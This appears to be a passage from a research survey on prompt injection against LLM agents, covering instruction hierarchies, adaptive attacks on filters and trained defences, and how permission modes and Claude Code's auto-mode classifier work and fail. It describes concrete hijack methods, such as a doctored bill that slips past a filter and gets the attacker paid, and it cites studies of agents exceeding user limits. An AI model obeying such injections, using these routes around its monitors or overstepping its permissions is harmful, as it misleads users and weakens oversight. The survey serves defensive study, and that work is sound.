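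Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested how well existing models handle up to 12 priority levels. They gave instructions priority numbers and told the model to follow the higher-priority one in each conflict. The conflicts were not attempts to deceive the model. In the coding tasks, for example, different instructions called for different indentation. The best of 13 models from early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Going from 6 levels to 12, with the same number of instructions to obey, reduced accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points.

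These scores understate how often the models follow individual instructions correctly, because one mistake fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 passed 61% of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length. Those tasks have six winning instructions on average, so if errors were independent, the model would be getting about 92% of them right. The models' sensitivity to the priority numbers is more worrying for security. Small changes that kept the numbers in the same order would not affect a model that simply compared ranks, but they changed whether the model passed on at least 8% of tasks for five of the six models tested.

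### What developers' rules say about tool outputs

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) directs models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Text from tools gets much less trust. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version, from 2024, which says that any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions", though only "by default", which allows for exceptions.

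*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' policies and finds the same default in the current Model Spec, where tool outputs have no authority of their own. The paper describes Anthropic's ranking for its Claude models as related but "explicitly non-strict", so a source's rank does not settle every conflict.

The Model Spec also has to cover requests that leave details open. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (2026), agents are expected to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Those details often come from tool outputs, such as the account number on a bill. Ranking instructions offers little protection if the bill has been doctored, because the agent can copy the account number without treating any sentence in the bill as an instruction.

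### When the user tells the agent to follow a file

Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a tool output. They may ask a coding agent to "follow the setup instructions in this file" or an assistant to "do what Anna asks in her email", and both are ordinary requests. Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule against following such instructions would make the agent useless for both, and they listed the rule among the things to refine in later work. Under the Model Spec's default, the user's request can give the file authority it would otherwise lack.

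If a stranger adds a line to the setup file, the agent reads it through the same tool call and with the same label as the steps the user wanted, and both draw their authority from the same sentence the user typed. Ranking by source can't separate them because they share one source. If the added line does not contradict the other steps, the agent should follow all of them. If it does, a common tie-break is to follow the later instruction, which would favor anyone who can write at the end of the file. Zhang and colleagues used this rule in their test, and Guo and colleagues gave it to a model that monitored responses.

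Finer labels would help if the software had a record of who wrote each line. Zhang and colleagues allow a priority number on any passage, so one file could contain text of several ranks, but they assume that the software already has the right numbers. A code repository may record who changed which line, but a PDF or a forwarded email usually does not.

Without such a record, the agent has to judge each line by whether it belongs to the job, which is hard when the job is broad. Setup instructions routinely have an agent download programs and run commands, so a harmful step can look much like the steps around it. *Silent Egress* (2026) notes that when an injection presents a harmful action as part of a legitimate task, training a model to refuse openly harmful requests may not help, because the model can regard the action as helpful.

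The symmetry claim therefore holds when a user gives authority to a whole file. The user can limit the damage by delegating less (for instance, by naming the steps to follow) or by relying on checks outside the model.

### Why models lose track of the source

Ranking also fails in simpler cases, where the user has delegated nothing. Ye and colleagues found that models go by a passage's style more than its label, which suggests one reason for these failures. If a model doesn't recognize a sentence as tool output, it can't rank it as tool output.

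Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might recognise that the text came from a web page and so ignore any command in it, however worded. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. Only the first would protect against attacks that the developers did not anticipate.

Ye and colleagues tested which one models rely on by adding text that imitated a model's own reasoning to a web page that an agent had to summarise. Ordinary injections had succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models, but those with the imitation reasoning succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. In a similar test with chat requests, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so success does not seem to have depended on the quality of the argument. Rewriting the text in a different style without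 changing the argument cut success from 61% to 10%. The models tested were GPT-5 and older or smaller ones, and developers may since have trained newer models to resist this trick. By Ye and colleagues' account, that would be another case of models recognising a familiar attack.

A defence that relies on suspicious patterns also affects the latitude a user can grant. If a model resists data theft by distrusting every request to upload a file, it will distrust the user's own uploads too. Making the model less obedient to attackers in this way also makes it less obedient to its user. Ye and colleagues argue this without measuring it. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the drawback can be small, since their trained model became better at handling harmless requests that looked forbidden, though its ordinary chat answers became slightly less popular.

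Models can also misrank instructions when no text imitates another source. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three open models contradictory system and user messages, for example about which language to answer in. The models followed the system message less than 18% of the time. Adding a sentence that insisted on the system message's instruction raised this to 32% at best. Editing the model's stored representation of the prompt to strengthen the system message and weaken the conflicting text raised it to as much as 92%. The models were several generations old, but the gap suggests that much of the failure lay in how they weighted the two messages, since they could follow the system message once its influence was increased. The method requires a program to mark which passage should take priority, so the model no longer works out the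 ranking by itself.

Even a model that reads every source label correctly depends on those labels being accurate. The software around a model rebuilds the prompt for each new call, and He and colleagues found that it can put third-party text in a position reserved for the user or the developer. The model then obeys instructions in that text while following the hierarchy exactly as trained. Better training cannot fix this, because the record of where the text came from is lost before the text reaches the model.

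### Trained defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most damaging evidence against trained defences. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Attackers' success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but rose above 90% for most of them when the team adapted its attacks to each defence.

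Two of the defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. The success rate rose to 96% when Nasr and colleagues used a language model to generate variations on an attack, repeatedly keeping the most promising ones and varying them again. Against StruQ, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case, although it only had to make the model print a set phrase. Most of the successful attacks on these trained defences imitated system-level text, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation.

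Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and feedback on each attempt, which a stranger sending one email to one inbox doesn't have. But if the agent is a public product, the stranger can open an account and practise on it first. The 96% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but not to how well the average malicious email would work.

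They attribute the failures partly to training on a fixed collection of attacks. Research on image classifiers had already found that this does not generalise, while training against attacks that adapt during training gives some real protection. Guo and colleagues use the second approach. Their results are better than Meta SecAlign's, but the two teams used different tasks and attackers, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

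Newer models generally resist prompt injection better, but they differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a large public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

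*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark released in October, gives less reassuring figures. Across the models it covers, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. For GPT-5, the judge's figure was 26.3%, far above its result in the competition. This may be partly because competition entries include many failed experiments by people still looking for an approach.

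### Whether better instruction-following makes injection easier

A model has to understand an instruction before it can obey it, so the models that best follow their users' instructions might also be the most likely to follow an attacker's. Early results suggested this. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports experiments from 2022 in which larger models were generally easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded about 24% of the time against the largest GPT-3 model, while smaller models often failed to follow the injected instruction. However, one of the smaller models was more vulnerable than the next size up.

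*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found a similar trade-off in small and older models. Every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follows instructions of all kinds. Attacks succeeded between a quarter and a tenth as often against models fine-tuned with JATMO, a defensive method, but models that did their task better also tended to be easier to hijack. *Silent Egress* predicts that the trade-off should extend to stronger models, because they use tools more reliably and can carry out more complicated injected instructions, but it tested only one small model.

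A model's general capability did not reliably predict how easily it was hijacked. In the public competition, models with higher scores on difficult science questions were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation (−0.31) was weak enough to be due to chance. *INFUSE* also found no consistent pattern. GPT-5.4's hijack rate was 12.6%, about half that of the older GPT-5, but the small GPT-5-Nano had the lowest rate of the three, at 8.4%.

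The studies disagree partly because of what they measured. The competition's correlation does not directly test the trade-off, because knowledge of science is a different skill from following instructions. Comparisons between models also mix the effects of ability with those of each developer's safety training. Guo and colleagues avoided this by comparing one model before and after training. Its resistance improved sharply, while its science score stayed the same and its mathematics score rose by one point. The results for older models probably reflect a minimum level of skill that a model needs before anyone can hijack it. Above that level, a model's training in how to treat different sources seems to matter more than its capability.

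## Experiments that vary how much the user's request leaves open

Attackers hijack agents more often when the user lets a file, an email or a web page decide what the agent should do. This supports OpenAI's advice against broad requests. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the wording of the request, because the largest effects come from comparing different tasks, not different wordings of the same task.

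### AutoDojo's three classes of task

For AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much each one leaves to content the agent reads along the way:

- A fully specified task names the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street". Questions that the agent can answer just by looking something up also belong here.
- A details-open task names the action but leaves an amount or a recipient for the agent to find, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt".
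- An action-open task leaves the action itself to outside content. In one example, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

They took 57 tasks from three of AgentDojo's workplaces (banking, Slack and travel) and paired them with attacker goals to make 389 cases. They left out the fourth workplace because its long documents often caused agents to complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. They then repeated the comparison on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks in software projects, shopping and everyday errands.

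Gemini 3.1 Pro writes AutoDojo's adaptive attacks over six rounds. In each round, it looks at the five best attempts so far, suggests why they worked and what kind of defence might be active, and writes a new version. It may turn a command into ordinary prose, a fake conversation or an entry in the style of the surrounding document. The attacker then uses the best new version. Running twelve rounds instead of six raised the success rate against one filter slightly, from 28.0% to 30.8%.

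The attacker never sees the user's request, so it has to write one text for all the requests that lead an agent to the same document, and its score counts successes across all of them. This makes the comparison between classes fairer, because no attack is tailored to one class's requests. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker separate feedback for each user task, its success rate on the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

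### Success rates by class

The table shows how often AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against five models with no defence.

| Model | Action open | Details open | Fully specified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 45.8% | 25.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

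The order is the same for the first four models, and it did not change under adaptive attacks, where GPT-5.4-mini's rates were 33.3%, 8.8% and 3.9%.

As models become harder to hijack, the gap in attack success between action-open and fully specified tasks shrinks in percentage points, from 44 for GPT-4o-mini to 23 for GPT-5.4-mini, but grows in relative terms. Attacks succeeded twice as often on action-open tasks as on fully specified ones with GPT-4o-mini, and about sixteen times as often with GPT-5.4-mini, although the latter ratio rests on just two successes on fully specified tasks. Broad requests therefore add less risk with the newer model, but a narrow request still removes most of the risk that remains.

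Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks. The fixed attack succeeded once in 389 cases and the adaptive attacks succeeded seven times. None of these successes came on an action-open task. The conditional form of the symmetry claim predicts this result for a model that hardly ever obeys injections. However, there were only 24 action-open cases, too few to rule out a true success rate of several per cent.

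The results on AgentDyn were less consistent. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 81.6% of action-open cases, 69.4% of details-open cases and 26.1% of fully specified ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the rates were 52.6%, 65.5% and 23.6%, so leaving the details open was riskier than leaving the action open. Fully specified requests were the safest for both models.

### Why filters fail when the content supplies the action

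Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. Two of them add warnings or markers to the prompt, and these made little difference to the pattern. One of the two puts delimiters around every tool output and adds an instruction never to follow commands inside them. With this defence, the fixed attack still hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 83.3%, 55.9% and 37.8% of cases, in the same order as in the table.

Four others are filters, which remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. PIGuard, for example, scores each sentence and deletes those that look like injected instructions. It stopped every fixed attack in all three classes, but adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini got through in 54.2% of action-open cases, 31.1% of details-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. Another filter, ProtectAI, let through 45.8%, 18.5% and 3.9%.

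One of the bill-payment cases shows how the adaptive attack works. In the fixed version, the bill contains a message addressed to the "AI assistant" that claims to come from the user and orders a transfer. PIGuard deletes almost all of it, and the agent finds nothing to pay. In the adaptive version, the bill lists a one-cent "account verification fee", names the attacker's account as the payee and notes that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard leaves the bill unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker and reports that it has settled the bill.

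Nothing in the second bill reads as a command to an AI system, so a filter that looks for commands has nothing to detect. A bill is supposed to tell the reader whom to pay and how much, and the user asked the agent to rely on it. A to-do list is harder to filter because it consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Deleting every instruction would delete the list itself, but keeping the list would also keep any item a stranger had added in the same style.

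Developers could train a filter on AutoDojo's attacks, but the attacker could then run the same search against the new filter. The filters also delete harmless text that the agent needs. With no attack, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

### Why limits on actions work better

The most effective defences in these experiments restrict what the agent can do, largely regardless of how the injected text is worded. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and a separate program enforces the list. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions from the request and checks each step against the plan. ROPE blocks a sensitive value, such as an account number, if it comes from untrusted content rather than from the user.

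With these three defences, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% in every class for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, under both fixed and adaptive attacks. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only read-only tools, so the agent could not make the attacker's payment or send the attacker's message, however the attacker phrased the request.

That protection in effect withdraws the discretion the user granted. An agent that may only read can look at the to-do list but cannot send the messages listed on it. In terms of the set argument, the defence keeps the set of possible actions small even though the request was broad. DRIFT reduced the share of attack-free tasks completed by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points on the same three models.

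The results were worse in other tests. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adaptive attacks got past Progent in five of 24 action-open cases (20.8%). On AgentDyn, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past Progent in 19.3% of action-open cases, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. Attacks got past ROPE in less than 4% of cases in every class, and the agent completed 43.3% of tasks.

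### What else differs between the classes

Of the 17 fully specified tasks in AutoDojo's AgentDojo results, 13 are travel requests, such as asking for a restaurant recommendation. Three of the four action-open tasks are in Slack, and the fourth is in banking. Slack was also the easiest setting to attack. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 71.4% of the time there, compared with 63.9% in banking and 43.6% in travel.

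If every task had its workplace's average success rate, whatever its class, the different mix of workplaces would still give 69% for action-open tasks and 49% for fully specified ones. That is a gap of about 19 points, compared with the 44 points Ma and colleagues observed. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 20 of 47 points. Up to two fifths of the gap might therefore come from the mix of workplaces rather than discretion. This may be an overestimate, since travel could have a low average partly because its tasks are well specified.

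Comparisons within a workplace avoid this problem but involve very few tasks. Banking is the only AgentDojo workplace with all three classes. Adaptive attacks there on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9% of cases, in the expected order. The 66.7% figure comes from a single request, which tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely.

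Ma and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that others might disagree with some of them. One of the four action-open tasks is only to read a web page, and could equally be labeled fully specified. A request to buy two more of the T-shirt the user bought last month is labeled fully specified, although the agent has to look up which shirt that was.

The amount of outside text the agent reads may matter more than any of this. In one fully specified AgentDyn task, the agent has to transfer a named code repository to a named user, which it can do without opening any messages. In an action-open task from the same set, it has to follow the instructions in John's email. If the attacker's text is in an email, an agent doing the first task may never see it, and the run counts as a failed attack even if the agent would have obeyed the text.

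AgentDyn's everyday errands offer a rough test of this explanation. Attack success rates in that group did not fall as requests became more specific, and they were above 66% in every class against an undefended GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent made similar tool calls for every class of request, and so came across a similar amount of injected text. They suggest that this is why the gap disappeared. If they are right, broad requests are dangerous mainly because they raise N, the number of outside items the agent reads, and have less effect on q, the chance that it obeys an injection it has read. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on one group of 20 tasks.

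AutoDojo's action-open tasks also differ from the request OpenAI warns about, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That request leaves the agent to judge which emails deserve a response, so a careful agent could still decline what a stranger asks. Nearly all of AutoDojo's action-open tasks tell the agent to carry out what a particular text or person asks. This gives the text authority, so ranking instructions by source no longer protects the agent. AutoDojo therefore gives good reason not to tell an agent to obey a document that others can edit, but it is weaker evidence about requests that leave the agent to use its own judgement.

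### Different wordings of similar tasks

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) studied agents that look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. In 65 of its tasks, a forum post, shared file or chat message contained both information the agent needed and an injection. The injection presented a harmful action, such as deleting a private key, as a necessary step in the user's task. The researchers gave the agents generic, loose or specific versions of the user's request. One specific request was to install version 2.4.0 of the Python package termcolor.

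Unprotected agents were most vulnerable when the request was generic. An agent can compare the text on the page with a specific request, but a request like "follow the instructions on screen" gives it no basis for comparison. Seip and colleagues considered such requests so hard to complete safely that their protected agent, SA-CUA, returns them to the user for more detail. The comparison between wordings isn't perfectly controlled, because the harmful action in each injection came from a pool of 24, and some of those actions may be easier to induce than others.

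Attacks also seem to succeed more often when the task depends more on the attacker's text. In the 65 tasks, attacks on an unprotected agent running on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in three runs for 46.2% of tasks. In another 42 tasks, where the agent only had to comment on a post or react to it and could ignore what the post said, attacks succeeded in 4.8%. The two sets used different attacks, which could account for some of the difference. Both sets include narrow requests, so a user can word a request precisely and still send the agent to a page it has to rely on.

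In a third set of tasks, Seip and colleagues kept the action the user had requested but tried to replace the user's intended value with the attacker's, for example by sending an email from an address that closely resembled a colleague's. These attacks succeeded in 43.6% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers also tried ten of their hardest attacks, drawn from several sets, on newer models with their default safeguards. None succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. In both cases, the user had asked for a sales report to be sent, and the model sent it to an impersonator.

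### Telling the agent where to look

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two nearly identical requests on a copy of LinkedIn. In both, the user wanted to know whether a job candidate could work in the European Union. One request told the agent to check the "About" section of the candidate's profile, and the other told it only to check the profile. The researchers placed injected text in one of four locations and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. The results combine three open-weight models.

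| Location of the injected text | Request names "About" | Request names only the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random post | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's post | 7% | 9% |
| The "About" section | 59% | 52% |
| The recommendations section | 20% | 29% |

Naming the "About" section in the request lowered the attack's success rate everywhere except in that section, where it rose from 52% to 59%. This is probably because the agent went to that section more reliably and stayed away from other text. Averaged over the four locations, the success rate fell only slightly, from 23.5% to about 22%. An attacker who can guess which section recruiters will ask about would do better against the more specific request.

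This experiment comes closer than AutoDojo to isolating the effect of wording, but it varies only where the agent looks. Both requests ask for the same information and tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to find it. The differences are also small compared with the effect of the attack's design. In another of Korgul and colleagues' experiments, on a copy of Gmail, the researchers kept the request and the 35 injected texts the same but replaced a link with a button. The success rate rose from 6–9% to 46–66%, depending on the model.

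Specific requests may also help attackers if they are predictable, because an attacker who knows that thousands of people ask their agents the same narrow question can write an injection to match it. Korgul and colleagues took injections that promised access to "the content" and changed a few words to mention the user's task, such as finding the details of a meeting. Across six models, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. They chose the two most vulnerable tasks for this test, so the effect on a typical task may be smaller.

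### Vague requests with no attacker

An agent can overstep what its user wanted without any prompt injection. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory or preparing a sales report. One version gave all the information needed. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and supporting software, 20,160 runs in total.

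| Information in the request | Task completed | Agent stayed within the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the limits were missing, agents completed as many tasks as before but nearly always did something the full version prohibited, such as opening a protected profile. Huang and colleagues scored these runs against limits the agents had never seen, and the benchmark deliberately supplied tools that crossed those limits. The 4.7% therefore shows that agents seldom inferred such limits for themselves, not that they disobeyed their users.

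This matters for injection because a program that monitors an agent needs a baseline of normal behaviour. If an agent often opens protected files when nobody is attacking it, the same action during an attack won't look unusual. Greater discretion would then raise c, the chance that the checks fail to block a harmful action. *AM-Bench* contains no attacks, so this is an inference from how the agents behaved, but their behaviour was consistent. None of the 2,880 runs with missing limits both completed the task and stayed within the limits.

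When the goal was vague, by contrast, agents usually failed to finish the task or stopped to ask for information, and they rarely crossed the limits. Missing or ambiguous context made them process about 67,000 more tokens per run than the average of 107,000 with complete information. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. In an environment with injected text, each additional source would be another place where an agent might read it.

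"Discretion" therefore covers at least three things with different risks. Leaving out the limits gives the agent more ways to do harm. Leaving out the context probably makes it read more, and leaving out the goal mostly keeps it from finishing. OpenAI's example, "take whatever action is needed", leaves out a little of each.

### Agents that decide what to suggest

Wang and colleagues studied proactive assistants with more discretion than any of the agents described so far. The user set a goal, such as choosing a product, and the assistant decided what to recommend, how to justify it and what further help to offer. A seller could influence all three decisions.

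The researchers tested these influences separately by adding different instructions to the product description. In one environment, with GPT-5 as both the assistant and the simulated user, the user chose the seller's product in 11.8% of cases without an attack. This rose to 43.8% when the description told the assistant to favour the product, and to 79.9% when it also told the assistant to connect the product with the user's needs. Adding an offer of follow-up help raised it to 88.2%.

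The instruction to connect the product with the user's needs was the most effective addition. The assistant had legitimate access to the user's preferences and wrote the argument itself. In a follow-up test, simulated users who were shown saved recommendations accepted 90.7% of those that correctly matched the product to their needs, 60.5% of longer ones without a personal match, and none of those that described the wrong configuration.

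The influence could also persist through a conversation. In 25 tasks with up to five exchanges each, the attacker wanted the user to accept a real burden, such as an unpaid responsibility. The user fully agreed in 24% of tasks with the attack, compared with 8% without it (six tasks and two). After the user had objected, the assistant continued to promote the attacker's goal in 31% of its replies, compared with 21% without the attack.

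These results show how an attacker can exploit discretion, but they do not show that more discretion makes the attack more effective. The assistant had the same freedom with and without the attack, and the researchers did not compare broad requests with narrow ones. Narrow requests probably make the attack less effective, since a user who asks for a particular product leaves little room for a biased recommendation. Measuring the difference would require giving the same assistant both kinds of request.

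### A cleaner experiment

A better test of discretion would vary only the wording of a task, keeping details such as the agent's tools, the accounts it can reach and the result the user wants the same. The versions in *AM-Bench* would be a good starting point, since each set describes one task and changes mainly one kind of information at a time. Researchers could then add an injection to a document that the agent must open under every wording, such as the email it has to answer. The attacker's goal would stay the same, and an adaptive attacker would get the same number of attempts against each wording.

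The experiment should also record separately whether the agent read the injection, tried to carry it out, and got the action past any checks. A single success rate combines all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads an injected email in 90% of runs with a broad request and 30% with a narrow one, and in both cases obeys the injection 10% of the times it reads it. With no checks, the attack success rates would be 9% and 3%. The whole difference would come from how often the agent read the email, because the wording had no effect on obedience. The user could keep the broad wording and get the same protection as the narrow request by limiting which emails the agent opens.

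## Experiments that vary the agent's permission setting

Researchers can vary a permission setting more cleanly than the wording of a request, because they can switch off an approval step without changing the task, the tools or the model. In these experiments, the setting makes a very large difference for models that readily follow injected instructions and almost none for models that rarely do. But even when general attacks rarely succeed against an agent, an attack designed to target the approval step still might.

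### The range of permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, and its competitors cover much of the same range under other names.

| What happens before an action runs | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| The agent may read and plan but not change anything | Claude Code's plan mode, OpenCode's Plan |
| A person approves each action that is not plainly safe | Claude Code's Manual mode |
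| File edits run freely, and a person approves most other changes | Claude Code's acceptEdits |
| Only actions the user approved in advance can run | Claude Code's dontAsk |
| A model reviews risky actions | Claude Code's auto mode, Auto-review in Codex and Cursor |
| Everything runs | Claude Code's bypassPermissions, Codex's Full Access, Cursor's Run Everything |

Defaults have moved towards automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every Claude plan, while sessions launched by a script still started in Manual mode. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents and confirmed that 30 had a mode that skips some or all confirmations. The user has to turn this mode on in 26 of those 30.

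### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode as a middle option between asking a person for approval, which people in practice nearly always give, and having no check at all. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes one layer that checks what the agent reads and another that checks what it does.

When the agent fetches a web page, a program scans the text for attempts to take control of the agent before adding it to the agent's prompt. If the program finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the page, so this layer can lower q, the chance that the agent obeys an injection, but it cannot block anything.

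When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code assigns it to one of three tiers:

- Reading and searching files runs at once, because it changes nothing. So do actions covered by the user's own standing permissions, except for permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
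- Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second examines the same material, reasoning step by step. It compares the action's real effect with more than twenty rules about what to block, then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

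When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Why the classifier never receives tool outputs

Claude Code gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it removes all tool outputs because an attacker's text arrives through them.

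In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent reads a file containing instructions to send the project's stored passwords and keys to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier receives the upload command but not the file, and it blocks the command because it finds no request from the user to send secrets to an outside address.

An attacker's cover story cannot persuade a classifier that never receives it, so a single attack is less likely to fool both the agent and its reviewer. But the attacker can still choose an action that looks like part of the user's task.

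The drawback is that the classifier has no information about where the details of an action came from. Anthropic notes that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up. Similarly, if a user asked an agent to pay an attached bill, the classifier would receive the request and the proposed payment, but not the bill. It could not distinguish the supplier's account number from one an attacker had written in, so it could only block both payments or allow both.

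Anthropic's rules lean towards blocking. When a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, the rules required a block because the user had not said which job. Auto mode therefore treats the user's words as the only source of authority, which makes it somewhat less convenient whenever the user leaves details open.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Including the agent's explanations and the tool outputs made it miss more actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

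When an agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's record, so the work looks fully authorised. Auto mode checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user said. It checks again at the end, reviewing the second agent's actions in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

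### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, an agent exceeded what its user had allowed, with no attacker involved.

| Actions tested | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
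| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With both stages, the classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. Because there were so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The synthetic leaks are the closest to prompt injection. They test the classifier as if the agent had already obeyed injected instructions, so they give an estimate of about 6% for c, the chance that a check fails to block a harmful action, when the attacks are not adapted to the classifier.

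In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite its history, but the classifier could treat those words as permission. This supports the prediction that broad requests weaken checks that compare an action with the request, but Anthropic did not report separate miss rates for broad and narrow requests.

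The classifier has since improved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

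### Removing review from six coding agents

Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on the same model, GLM-5.2. In each agent's project files, they described harmful actions, such as emptying a job queue before applying a repair, as necessary steps in the work. They compared a setting that skipped approval with one that sent each approval request to a second model, Qwen3.8-27B. They counted how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred, rather than scoring whole runs.

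Without review, 95.6% of the harmful effects occurred, compared with 29.2% with review. The agents also passed more of the checks on the user's task without review (95.4%, compared with 77.1%), because the reviewer had refused some legitimate steps.

Review protected some of the six agents much better than others. The attacker achieved 81.7% of the intended effects in Codex, 43.3% in Claude Code and none in Qwen Code. Since the model, the reviewer and the tasks were the same, the difference probably comes from which actions each program sends for approval and how it presents them. However, Qwen Code passed only half of the task checks under review, while Claude Code did about equally well with and without it. Zhu and colleagues used only two tasks for this comparison, so a different pair could change the order.

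GLM-5.2 obeyed almost every injection when nothing stopped it. For a model like that, approval is nearly the whole defence.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

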